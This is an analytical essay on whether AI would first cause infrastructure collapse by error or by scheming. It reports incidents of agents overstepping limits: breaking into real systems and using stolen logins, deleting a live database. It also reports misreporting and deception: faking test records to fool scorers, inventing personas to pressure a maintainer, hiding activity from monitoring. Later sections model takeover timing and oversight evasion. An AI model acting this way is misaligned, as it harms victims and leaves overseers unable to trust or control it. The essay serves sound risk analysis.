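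Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. It correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the environment. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had never heard of, and Mythos 5 used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

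The third agent, an unreleased research model, broke into a company's application, then noticed that the machine had no connection to the test, concluded that its target was real, and stopped. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that it comes from three isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison.

Mythos 5's mistake is the most relevant to infrastructure. Unlike the agent with the power bill, it considered the right question and had evidence pointing to the right answer, but still reached the wrong one. An agent with access to a grid's controls could similarly decide that the grid was simulated, particularly if it had trained mostly on a simulated one.

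### Who the agents tried to deceive

The Hugging Face agents put much effort into falsifying records. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in this among at least a fifth of the agents whose records they studied, and about 7 per cent of the records contained commands whose results an agent had successfully faked. All the successful fakes they found were small tests, meant as steps towards fooling the scorer. The agents also worked around automatic security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

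The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided that the ethical risk was too great, although it continued with the rest of the attack. The attack could therefore have been more disruptive than it was. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that the agent he had tracked "wasn't trying to break things".

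In AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive people directly. The institute gave seven models internet access and a cybersecurity challenge, and ran the test 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

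Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Each model usually stayed within bounds on much the same task, so a handful of trial runs could easily have missed the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because faulty instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

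AISI concludes that the agent deceived people to finish its task, but can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent may hide something simply because discovery would interfere with its current task, so concealment is weak evidence of a long-term plan.

The finding that the Hugging Face agents rarely tried to hide from people is much less certain than the basic facts of the break-in. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, looked almost entirely at one week in July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were too many to read by hand. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that it could have misled them.

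### Accidents in ordinary use, and a water attack

Agents have also caused harm when nobody asked them to attack anything. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. This incident resembles the blackout caused by the agent with the power bill more closely than any of the break-ins do, because an agent doing routine work destroyed something valuable for no purpose. But the damage was limited to one customer, who recovered his data.

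In a more serious attack on 26 and 27 July 2026, someone interfered with the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the water plant in Braham shut down and that the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. The attacks reportedly also reached six other states (Shea, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, 2026). Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine systems.

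There is no public evidence that AI had any part in this attack. Officials have not named the attacker. A researcher at the security company Tenable thought the methods resembled those of groups linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but investigators have not confirmed a connection. Even if the attackers used AI, the attack would be human-directed misuse and wouldn't count for or against the forecast.

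The attack is more useful as evidence about recovery. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the utilities kept running by switching to manual operation. Manual operation would also have greatly limited the harm from an AI that disabled the same controls, as long as the staff still knew how to run the pumps by hand.

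### Incidents that nobody notices

All these cases became public because somebody noticed them and was willing to disclose them. An agent that hides well is less likely to be in the record, so the record probably makes AI systems look less secretive than they are. Suppose that agents cause 120 incidents a year and try to conceal 20 of them. If people notice half of the 100 open incidents but only one in twenty of the concealed ones, the record will contain 50 open incidents and one concealed one. Concealed incidents would then make up 2 per cent of the record but 17 per cent of the total.

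People have missed incidents even when the agents weren't hiding. The Hugging Face attack was over by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Anthropic found its three incidents only because the OpenAI case prompted it to search its old tests. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

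Companies can also know about an incident without announcing it. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

Searching the records of every test run is a better way to find unnoticed failures than waiting for a victim to complain. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave if they had the chance, because most of those runs may never have had a working internet connection. Such a search also depends on agents leaving accurate records of what they did, and the Hugging Face agents were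 learning to falsify theirs.

The record is least informative about strategic AIs that are waiting to act. An agent that pays its bills and reports faults promptly while it waits would not cause an incident, so even a perfect search for past break-ins would not find it. These cases show little long-term plotting, which is some evidence that the agents involved were not plotting, but very little evidence about agents that have behaved well so far.

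## Which kind of collapse comes first, and what it would reveal

We can't estimate from the incidents so far how often AI would cause an infrastructure collapse, but we can use invented rates to clarify what the forecast means and what it leaves open. Suppose erratic AI causes an average of 0.02 collapses a year, or one every fifty years, while human-directed misuse causes 0.05 a year and strategic AI causes 0.002.

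### Competing causes

If the rates stay constant and the causes are independent, the chance that a particular cause produces the first collapse is its share of the total rate:

P(cause i comes first) = rate of i ÷ sum of all the rates

The rates add up to 0.072, so the first collapse comes from an erratic system 28 per cent of the time, from misuse 69 per cent and from a strategic system 3 per cent.

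Leaving misuse aside, an erratic collapse comes before a strategic one 91 per cent of the time, so the forecast would probably be right. But if we knew only that a collapse had happened and that AI had played a part, misuse would be the more likely cause by more than two to one.

Misuse may be common. As titotal points out, few people would want to rule the world, but plenty would like to run a country, seize a billion-dollar company or rob Fort Knox. These aims are also much easier to achieve, so flawed but powerful AI could help people with them long before any AI could take over the world. But the states best able to black out an enemy's cities may hold back because they fear retaliation, a reason unrelated to AI.

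The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. A strategic AI's reason to spare the grid weakens as it gains its own power supply and repair robots. Suppose the strategic rate starts at 0.002 and doubles every year, while the erratic rate stays at 0.02. The strategic rate overtakes the erratic rate after about 3.3 years. Leaving misuse aside again, a first collapse within five years would have a 54 per cent chance of coming from an erratic system. For a first collapse within ten years, the chance would be only 15 per cent.

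The rate of collapses caused by erratic systems would probably grow too, as operators gave AI more to do. The forecast therefore depends on which rate is higher today and which grows faster.

### Working backwards from the damage

After a collapse, investigators would have evidence beyond these rates. They might find, for instance, that the AI had also cut off its own electricity. We can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each cause given that evidence. We multiply each cause's rate by the chance that a collapse of that kind would disable the systems the AI needs to run, then divide by the sum of these products for all the causes.

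| Cause | Yearly rate | Share of first collapses | Chance of disabling the AI's support | Share if the support was disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic AI | 0.02 | 28% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Human-directed misuse | 0.05 | 69% | 0.4 | 66% |
| Strategic AI | 0.002 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

With these numbers, learning that the AI had ruined itself would cut the chance of a strategic cause to about an eighth of what it was. It would hardly help distinguish error from misuse, because a person who blacks out an enemy's region may not care whether the AI they used keeps running.

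If the infrastructure supporting the AI had survived, error would account for about 24 per cent of cases, misuse for 72 per cent and a strategic AI for 4.5 per cent. So an AI that came through a collapse unharmed would still probably not be strategic, and might just have been running on a different grid.

The weakest number in the table is the 0.05, the estimated share of strategic collapses that ruin the AI responsible. A strategic AI has good reason to protect the systems it depends on, but the low yearly rate of strategic collapses already reflects that, so it doesn't justify a low figure here too. The 0.05 applies only to strategic AIs that went ahead and caused a collapse, and many of those may have done so because they misjudged the danger to themselves. If the share were half, learning that the AI had ruined itself would barely change the probability that it was strategic, which would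 stay at about 3 per cent.

### What would tell the causes apart

To distinguish error from misuse, investigators would need to know what people had told the AI to do. An order to open circuit breakers, a stolen login or a ransom demand would point to misuse. If the AI's only instruction was to keep a power bill down, error would be more likely.

Investigators could also replay the day of the failure repeatedly on a simulated grid, using a copy of the agent. If the copy blacked out the region every time while following harmless instructions, they would have found a consistent mistake. If it never did, they would learn less, because the original failure might have been rare or the agent might have recognised the simulation.

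A strategic AI might leave signs of preparation, such as copies of itself on other grids, batteries that its work didn't require, or records deleted before the power failed. None of these would be conclusive, since a well-run data centre also keeps backups and batteries. They would be stronger evidence if the AI had hidden them from its operators.

The most direct evidence would be a record of the AI's reasoning, as the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows. In the first weeks after the attack, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues inferred from the agents' reasoning that the aim involved the scorer instead. This correction didn't change whether the attack counted as erratic, because both aims are narrow. After a blackout, a similar correction could matter a great deal, because an agent that opened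 the wrong breaker by mistake might have sent the same command as one that wanted to see how far an outage would spread.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should examine what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

Such records may be unreliable or hard to find. Platformer notes that the agents mostly failed to falsify their records, but that future agents might succeed and make an incident impossible to reconstruct. OpenAI also found the cause of the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes how agents in a separate test found keys that the attackers had left in a shared cache and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. This set off an alarm on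 19 July, which led OpenAI to the earlier attack. Investigators of a collapse might also lack the electricity and working networks that OpenAI's investigators had throughout.

Even good records of the damage can mislead investigators about whether the AI was erratic or strategic. If an erratic agent in Oregon blacked out Italy, its own servers would keep running, so it would look more careful than it was. A strategic AI with copies at twenty sites could lose one of them in a blackout and look self-destructive. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports a small example, in which the Hugging Face agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents as a way to further the aims of the "collective". If a collapse shut down the agent responsible, investigators would therefore also have to check whether other copies with the same aim were still running.

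A strategic AI might also make its attack look like an accident, such as a faulty software update. If investigators were known to treat self-inflicted damage as a sign of innocence, the AI could mislead them by shutting down just a few of its own servers.

Observers could also make the opposite mistake and take incompetence for malice. titotal argues that a death caused by a malicious AI and one caused by an incompetent AI could look very similar to an outsider. In one of his examples, a military drone whose goal is to attack only enemy fighters mistakes a paintball club for soldiers and bombs it. People who saw only the bombing might easily conclude that the drone had turned on civilians.

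### The most overconfident plotter

The rate of 0.002 treats strategic AIs as a single source of risk, but when the first attack comes depends on how many there are and how much their judgements differ. In titotal's simulation, a thousand AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years.

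We can get nearly the same answer without a simulation. If the guesses are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average time of the first attempt is

E(first attempt) = μ − σ × mₙ

where μ is the average guess, σ is the standard deviation and mₙ is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a thousand AIs, mₙ is about 3.24, so the first attempt comes after 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5 years. For ten AIs, mₙ is about 1.54 and the first attempt comes after 6.9 years. The averages are a little lower than the most common times in the simulation because a few very early attempts pull them down.

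With three AIs, the average is 8.3 years. In the simulation, the first attack had a decent chance of coming on time only when there were so few plotters, and it was equally likely to come at least four years early.

The formula assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes. AIs that learned from the same data might all be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two guesses is ρ, the average becomes

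E(first attempt) = μ − σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

because only the part of the error that differs between AIs can make one of them go first. With a thousand AIs and a correlation of 0.9, the first attempt comes after 10 − 2 × 0.316 × 3.24 years, or about 8. Four independent AIs would give almost the same result.

Shared errors also make it less certain that the first attempt will come too soon. If a thousand AIs guess independently, there is practically no chance that all of them will wait the full ten years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about one in seven, because sometimes every AI is too pessimistic at once.

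In reality, AIs would also appear at different times, so a second version of the simulation releases them over five years. During that period, the preparation they actually need falls from ten years to one, and their guesses about it become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the AI responsible typically attacked 7.6 years too soon. A poor forecaster had usually attacked before the good ones were released.

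titotal needed rather unusual numbers to get a well-prepared AI to attack first. In that version, AIs appeared over fifty years, and the preparation time they needed fell from a hundred years to one. Even the most overconfident early AIs were still preparing when much better ones arrived and won. When titotal reduced the starting preparation time from a hundred years to seventy, the first attack was premature again.

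Some AIs might be cautious enough to allow for their own errors and wait until they were almost certain to win. But a single incautious AI could attack early. An AI that valued victory highly enough might attack even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

These simulations count against the forecast. If there are many plotting AIs and their judgements vary widely, a strategic collapse could come early. However, the AI that most misjudges its chances is probably also bad at carrying out an attack. An AI that attacks seven years before it is ready might only break into a few bank accounts. The danger to infrastructure comes from moderately capable AIs, which can't defeat humanity but can break a grid while trying.

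One attempt could also lead to others. If people discovered one AI plotting an attack, others with similar plans might expect a crackdown and act before it came. Repair crews would find several hurried attacks in the same week much harder to contain than one, even if each was badly planned.

The simulations leave out developers' efforts to stop an attack. One objection to titotal's kind of reasoning is that developers would catch the clumsy attempts, so the first AI to get past them would be more capable than the most overconfident plotter. The better developers were at catching attempts, the later the first successful one would come and the more dangerous it would be.

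### Between harmless and unstoppable

All these premature attacks require an AI that can do great harm but cannot win. When Kokotajlo asked about warning shots in 2020, he doubted that AIs would stay at that stage for long, because he thought there was only a very narrow range of capability between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at taking over. He thought an AI in that range would probably know it was there and wait. He gave about a 5 per cent chance that one would gamble anyway, get partway to taking over and fail.

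One reply questioned whether this was true of people. Hardly anyone could take over a country, but a great many people could kill or frighten others, so the range between the two looks narrow only if frightening damage means something close to a takeover. The reply also predicted that AI systems would embezzle money, threaten their users and desert from armies, and then try to cover it up. It gave perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that nearly all dangerous AIs would share the aim of taking over the world.

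The events of 2026 support the reply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face alarmed many people but were nowhere near able to run the world. They weren't trying to, so the attack is weak evidence about when an AI with that aim would act. It also doesn't prove that the range between those two levels of ability is wide. Platformer quotes Cotra as saying that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". If she is right, AIs may not take long to cover the remaining distance.

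For an erratic system, the lower end of the range depends more on access than on intelligence. As titotal puts it, a programmable calculator could kill billions if somebody were dumb enough to connect it to nuclear launch systems. An agent needs far less intelligence to open the wrong breaker than to take over. Erratic collapses could therefore become possible well before AIs reach Kokotajlo's range, and remain possible while they pass through it.

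The forecast depends on how long AIs take to go from gaining access to being unstoppable. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of an erratic collapse is 2 per cent if this takes one year and 18 per cent if it takes ten. A very fast rise in capability would probably leave no time for any collapse before a takeover. Titotal accepts that his own argument would also fail in that case, though he thinks it extremely unlikely.

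### AIs that resemble each other

The correlation of 0.9 was an arbitrary choice, but there are reasons to expect AIs to be very similar. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that training the first advanced AI will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and most other organisations will pay to use it instead of training their own. Competitors will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. The first AI may also help to build the next one and pass on its flaws.

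Hubinger concludes that advanced AIs will probably be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. If they are misaligned and deceptive, he expects them to cooperate easily and turn on people at the same moment, in a way people can't reverse. They would also have less reason to act early to avoid being replaced, since their replacements would probably have similar goals.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects AIs to share their basic design but not the further training that prepares each one for a particular job. He thinks this further training strongly affects whether an AI is aligned. He also points out that people are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical AIs could come into conflict if each wanted something for itself, such as control of the same computers.

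Hubinger answers that further training matters only up to a point. He thinks that once an AI is general enough to do every job, more training mostly determines which job it does and leaves its underlying aim unchanged. Neither has settled this by experiment, and the answer may depend on the training method.

Shah also objects that if AIs gradually become better at deception, some should try it while they are still bad at it and get caught. He argues that people would miss these early failures only if AIs as a group jumped suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a successful revolt. He gave a 60 per cent chance that deceptive AI would cause major, newsworthy damage before a takeover, and a 20 per cent chance that an AI would try and fail to take over the world. Those figures assume no sudden jump, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs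 could do such harm.

A defender of Hubinger's view replied with the example of a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship may give the captain no warning, even if their strength grows gradually, because they keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them. Similarly, AIs could steadily improve at taking over, deceiving people and judging whether they would win. If they became good at deception and judgement before they were strong enough to take over, their first attempt could succeed.

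Most of the disagreement with titotal is about how well AIs can judge their chances of taking over the world. His simulations assume that at least some AIs stay bad at this. An AI can't easily practise, because testing a takeover plan would risk exposure. That makes his assumption the more plausible one for early AIs, although shared training could still give them all the same wrong estimate.

The Hugging Face attack offers some support to both Hubinger and Shah. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given the same task formed teams with their "exact duplicates". But the agent that handed out much of the work complained that too many were duplicating effort, and the agents left a long trail of messages. Similar AIs can evidently cooperate on a large scale, but doing so quietly is harder.

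If Hubinger is right, the forecast is more likely to be true. Alarmingly, highly similar plotters would make few early attempts, so nearly all early AI-caused collapses would be erratic. Similarity would also make erratic collapses more likely, because copies of one agent share its mistakes. If Shah is right, plotters would vary more and get caught more often, but one of them might bring down a grid before any erratic system did.

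### What the absence of a collapse shows

Five years without a collapse would be weak evidence against a rate of one erratic collapse every five years, and almost no evidence against a rate of one every fifty. At one every fifty years, or 0.02 a year, there is a 90 per cent chance that five years will pass without an erratic collapse. At one every five years, the chance is still 37 per cent. People may nevertheless take five years without a collapse as a sign that AI systems are safe.

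Years without a collapse would be even weaker evidence about strategic AIs. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. A scheming AI, in his sense, is misaligned, seeks power and plots against its creators, for example by pretending to be aligned. If scheming AIs caused collapses at our strategic rate of 0.002 a year, five years without a collapse would lower that chance only to 24.8 per cent by Bayes' rule.

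Not finding other evidence would be more informative. If scheming is a big problem, Greenblatt thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that people will find a smoking gun and a 45 per cent chance that they won't before AI is very powerful. If we assume that a smoking gun never turns up when AIs aren't scheming, then failing to find one would reduce the 25 per cent to

(0.25 × 0.45) ÷ (0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75) = 0.13

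or 13 per cent. That is a substantial change, but it leaves about one chance in eight that the AIs are scheming and nobody has caught them.

Davidson, another participant in the debate about scheming, is more confident that evidence would appear. He argues that if weak schemers simply behaved well, people could have them design tests to catch the next generation. A later AI would have to be much smarter than the designers of those tests to cause a catastrophe at its first attempt without being caught. If this raised the chance of a smoking gun to 90 per cent, failing to find one would reduce the 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. But the weak schemers would have to do this work honestly, and they might share an aim with the AIs they were supposed to catch.

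How developers train AIs can also be better evidence than a lack of disasters. For example, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15 per cent for the first AIs able to make alignment research ten times faster. Its author might have guessed around 25 per cent in 2022. One reason for the drop is that the ways current models cheat for reward mostly don't favour the development of schemers. The estimate hardly changes for AIs vastly more capable than people.

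Quiet years may also result from successful repairs. Developers fix the failures they can see, so they remove erratic systems much faster than patient ones. Suppose 95 out of 100 dangerous systems fail visibly and the other five wait. If each round of repairs fixes 90 per cent of the visible failures and none of the hidden ones, the patient systems' share rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. Only about six dangerous systems would remain, a great improvement, but about five of them would be the kind that testing had missed.

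This assumes that repairs never help with patient systems, which is probably too pessimistic. Better training could remove some hidden aims along with the visible faults, and a limit on what an agent can switch off works regardless of the agent's aims. But if operators cut the erratic rate from 0.02 to 0.001 and the strategic rate stayed at 0.002, the forecast would no longer hold, because the first collapse, leaving misuse aside, would be strategic two times out of three.

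## Whether such a collapse would serve as a warning

If the forecast is right, the first AI-caused collapse will come from an erratic system rather than the strategic one people fear most. Investigators might find that an agent never checked which power line supplied its own servers. People would then have to decide whether they could learn anything from that error about an AI that makes few mistakes and hides its aims.

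Whether a disaster works as a warning depends on how people interpret it as well as on the damage. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly in 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, and that what one person takes as a warning another will dismiss as a minor, easily patched bug.

### Two predictions of the public reaction

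In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would give no warning, because it wouldn't attack clumsily enough to fail. They think any disaster people could learn from would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent AI, and they doubt people would respond by restricting superintelligence. In their example, a terrorist tricks an AI into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies could then say that the AI was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution is a smarter AI.

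That reply would suit a grid failure caused by an erratic system even better. If the agent with the power bill blacked out a region because it never considered its own electricity supply, its developer could promise that a new version would consider it. The promise might well be true, since better models make fewer mistakes on a given task. The developer could therefore use the disaster to argue for more capable AI without saying anything false.

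Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people get used to bad news. By 2025, AIs had tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests, and most people were unconcerned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem familiar. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the danger could grow greatly without a matching increase in damage.

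Titotal thinks a much stronger reaction is likely. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and for the next twenty years air passengers had to take off their shoes at security checks. The Chernobyl accident helped to hold back nuclear power for decades, despite what he considers a surprisingly low death toll. If an AI killed people, its maker might explain that it had malfunctioned rather than rebelled, but titotal doubts that journalists or the public would care about the difference. He accepts that severe restrictions might be an irrational response to a bug, but expects people to demand them anyway.

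A feeble attack might instead reassure people that AI was harmless. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were very few attacks, because otherwise people would notice them getting stronger. In his story, though, people are slow to act. After the first deaths, developers promise that their newest design won't rebel, and people regain some trust after a few quiet years. The major powers ban nearly all AI development only after another AI releases a virus that kills several thousand people.

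The disagreement is largely about whether people would count each incident as separate evidence. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI could escape human control, and that each incident is twice as likely if it could. Three incidents, counted separately, would raise the politician's estimate to 47 per cent. If the politician dismissed the second and third as the same bug again, the estimate would rise only to 18 per cent. Erratic failures are easy to dismiss like this because developers can often fix the particular fault.

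People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders came close to ordering nuclear attacks several times. Some take these near misses as proof of how dangerous the weapons are. Others point out that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945 and conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

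In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more advanced AI proposed eight conditions that a warning shot should meet. One case they considered was a deliberate cyberattack on infrastructure in which AI played an important part.

| Condition | What it asks | A deliberate cyberattack using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will it happen? | Plausible, since there are many targets and attackers need less and less skill |
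| Timely | Will it come early enough to prevent something worse? | Plausible, since AI can already carry out much of an attack |
| Visceral | Will it make a strong impression? | Yes, if it interrupts a service people rely on |
| Sudden | Will people experience it as a single moment? | Uncertain, because attacks may increase gradually |
| Unexpected | Will it change people's beliefs? | Only if the harm or the AI's contribution is surprising |
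| Attributed to AI | Will people think AI caused it? | Probably |
| Backlash | Will it turn people against AI development? | Doubtful, because they may want more AI for defence |
| Response ready | Is a workable policy available? | The researchers didn't grade this |

A faulty AI agent with access to a power grid could cause a failure by mistake. It would need no motive, whereas a criminal has to expect a ransom and a state has to risk retaliation. Nobody knows how often such a mistake would grow into a collapse.

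In the forecast, the collapse comes before AI becomes self-sufficient, but that may still be too late for it to serve as a warning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls that attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over while they still need human workers. If so, people's chance to respond could be gone long before AI is self-sufficient.

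An outage makes a stronger impression by disrupting daily life than by showing technical skill. In 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The following year, another attack briefly disconnected a substation outside Kyiv. Neither attack made much lasting impression outside the security profession.

In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow as a precaution. Drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, prices jumped, and the White House got involved. The attack did no physical damage but affected ordinary people far more than the attacks in Ukraine had.

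An infrastructure collapse would easily make this kind of impression. A short blackout might not, even if the AI's mistake was just as dangerous. The Colonial Pipeline case also suggests that much of the disruption could come from precautionary shutdowns. If grid operators switched off every copy of a faulty agent and had too few trained people to do its work, the public might notice the effects of the shutdown more than the original fault.

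A blackout is also sudden, although people might be used to blackouts after a series of smaller ones. It would probably surprise the public more than a cyberattack, especially if nobody had meant any harm and the agent had worked well for years. Engineers might be less surprised, since faulty equipment and software have always caused blackouts.

It would be much harder to convince people that AI was to blame than after an AI cyberattack. An AI attacker may be recognizable by its unusual speed, and the company that supplies the model may find the attack in its own records. But commands from an agent that already works for a grid operator would look routine. The trouble might also begin with a storm or a failed power line, and the agent might then make it worse. The operator, the equipment manufacturer and the AI company would all have reason to blame each other or the weather.

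The collapse would serve as a warning only if people believed that AI caused it, and an accurate report would not be enough to convince them. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that political groups who get their news from different feeds now have different beliefs about what is happening in the world. Some of these groups might never hear what the investigators found, or might not believe it.

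If people did blame AI, an accident could produce more backlash than an attack by a foreign state, because much of the anger after an attack would be directed at that state. But people might still direct their anger at data centres, which are already unpopular, rather than at the AI agent. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres that year. Such measures might slow AI down, but they wouldn't limit what an agent can do to a grid.

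### What an erratic collapse could teach

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, and engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, nobody can trace the fault inside it that precisely. Its developer retrains it until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

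Investigators of a grid failure could still learn from it, because many of the faults would lie outside the model. They might never learn why an agent opened a circuit breaker, but they could find out who had given it permission and why the outage spread. They could also look for faults in the recovery plan, such as equipment that the emergency itself makes unusable. On Apollo 1, the crew had to release the cabin's pressure before they could open the hatch, and the controls for doing so were behind the fire. Storing a grid's restart plan on a server that loses power in the outage is a similar mistake, and engineers can correct it without understanding the AI.

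An erratic collapse would therefore be good evidence that operators had given AI too much access and prepared too little for recovery, but poor evidence about whether more capable systems are patient and hostile. If such a collapse is equally likely whether or not they are, then by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of scheming before the collapse should still accept it afterwards.

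An erratic collapse might be weak evidence that schemers exist, because careless developers could let through both clumsy agents and scheming ones. If such a collapse were 1.2 times as likely in a world with schemers, the 25 per cent probability that they exist would rise to about 29 per cent. The collapse should do much more to raise people's estimates of the harm a schemer could cause, since they would have seen what an agent with that access can do by mistake.

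titotal could be right that people would respond usefully to a malfunction, even if they mistook it for a rebellion. They might demand rules that would help in either case, such as a limit on how many breakers an agent can open. Making the agent smarter, by contrast, would prevent only its mistakes, and could make a hostile agent more dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians might use a minor disaster caused by a dumb AI to ban superintelligence, but only if enough people in government already wanted a ban. The United States similarly responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some American officials already wanted to remove.

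### How people reacted in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face allows a partial test of these predictions, because its agents had a narrow goal and no long-term plan against humanity. Many people still took it as a warning of much worse. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and concluded that the most advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They didn't need evidence of a plot to reach that conclusion, as titotal had predicted.

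Public concern was also high. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But a single poll can't show how much of this concern came from the incidents, since people also worried about their jobs.

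Another September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and an even larger share worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents thought the United States had to compete with China.

Some of the first responses involved more AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to push for the quick release of its latest model. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the alliance came out of frustration that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese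 models because it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best ones. Better defences are a sensible response to a break-in, but they don't slow the development of the systems that caused it.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

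People can learn this kind of lesson well from an erratic failure, because OpenAI could find and close the routes its agents might take without knowing what the agents were aiming for. Outside reviewers found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

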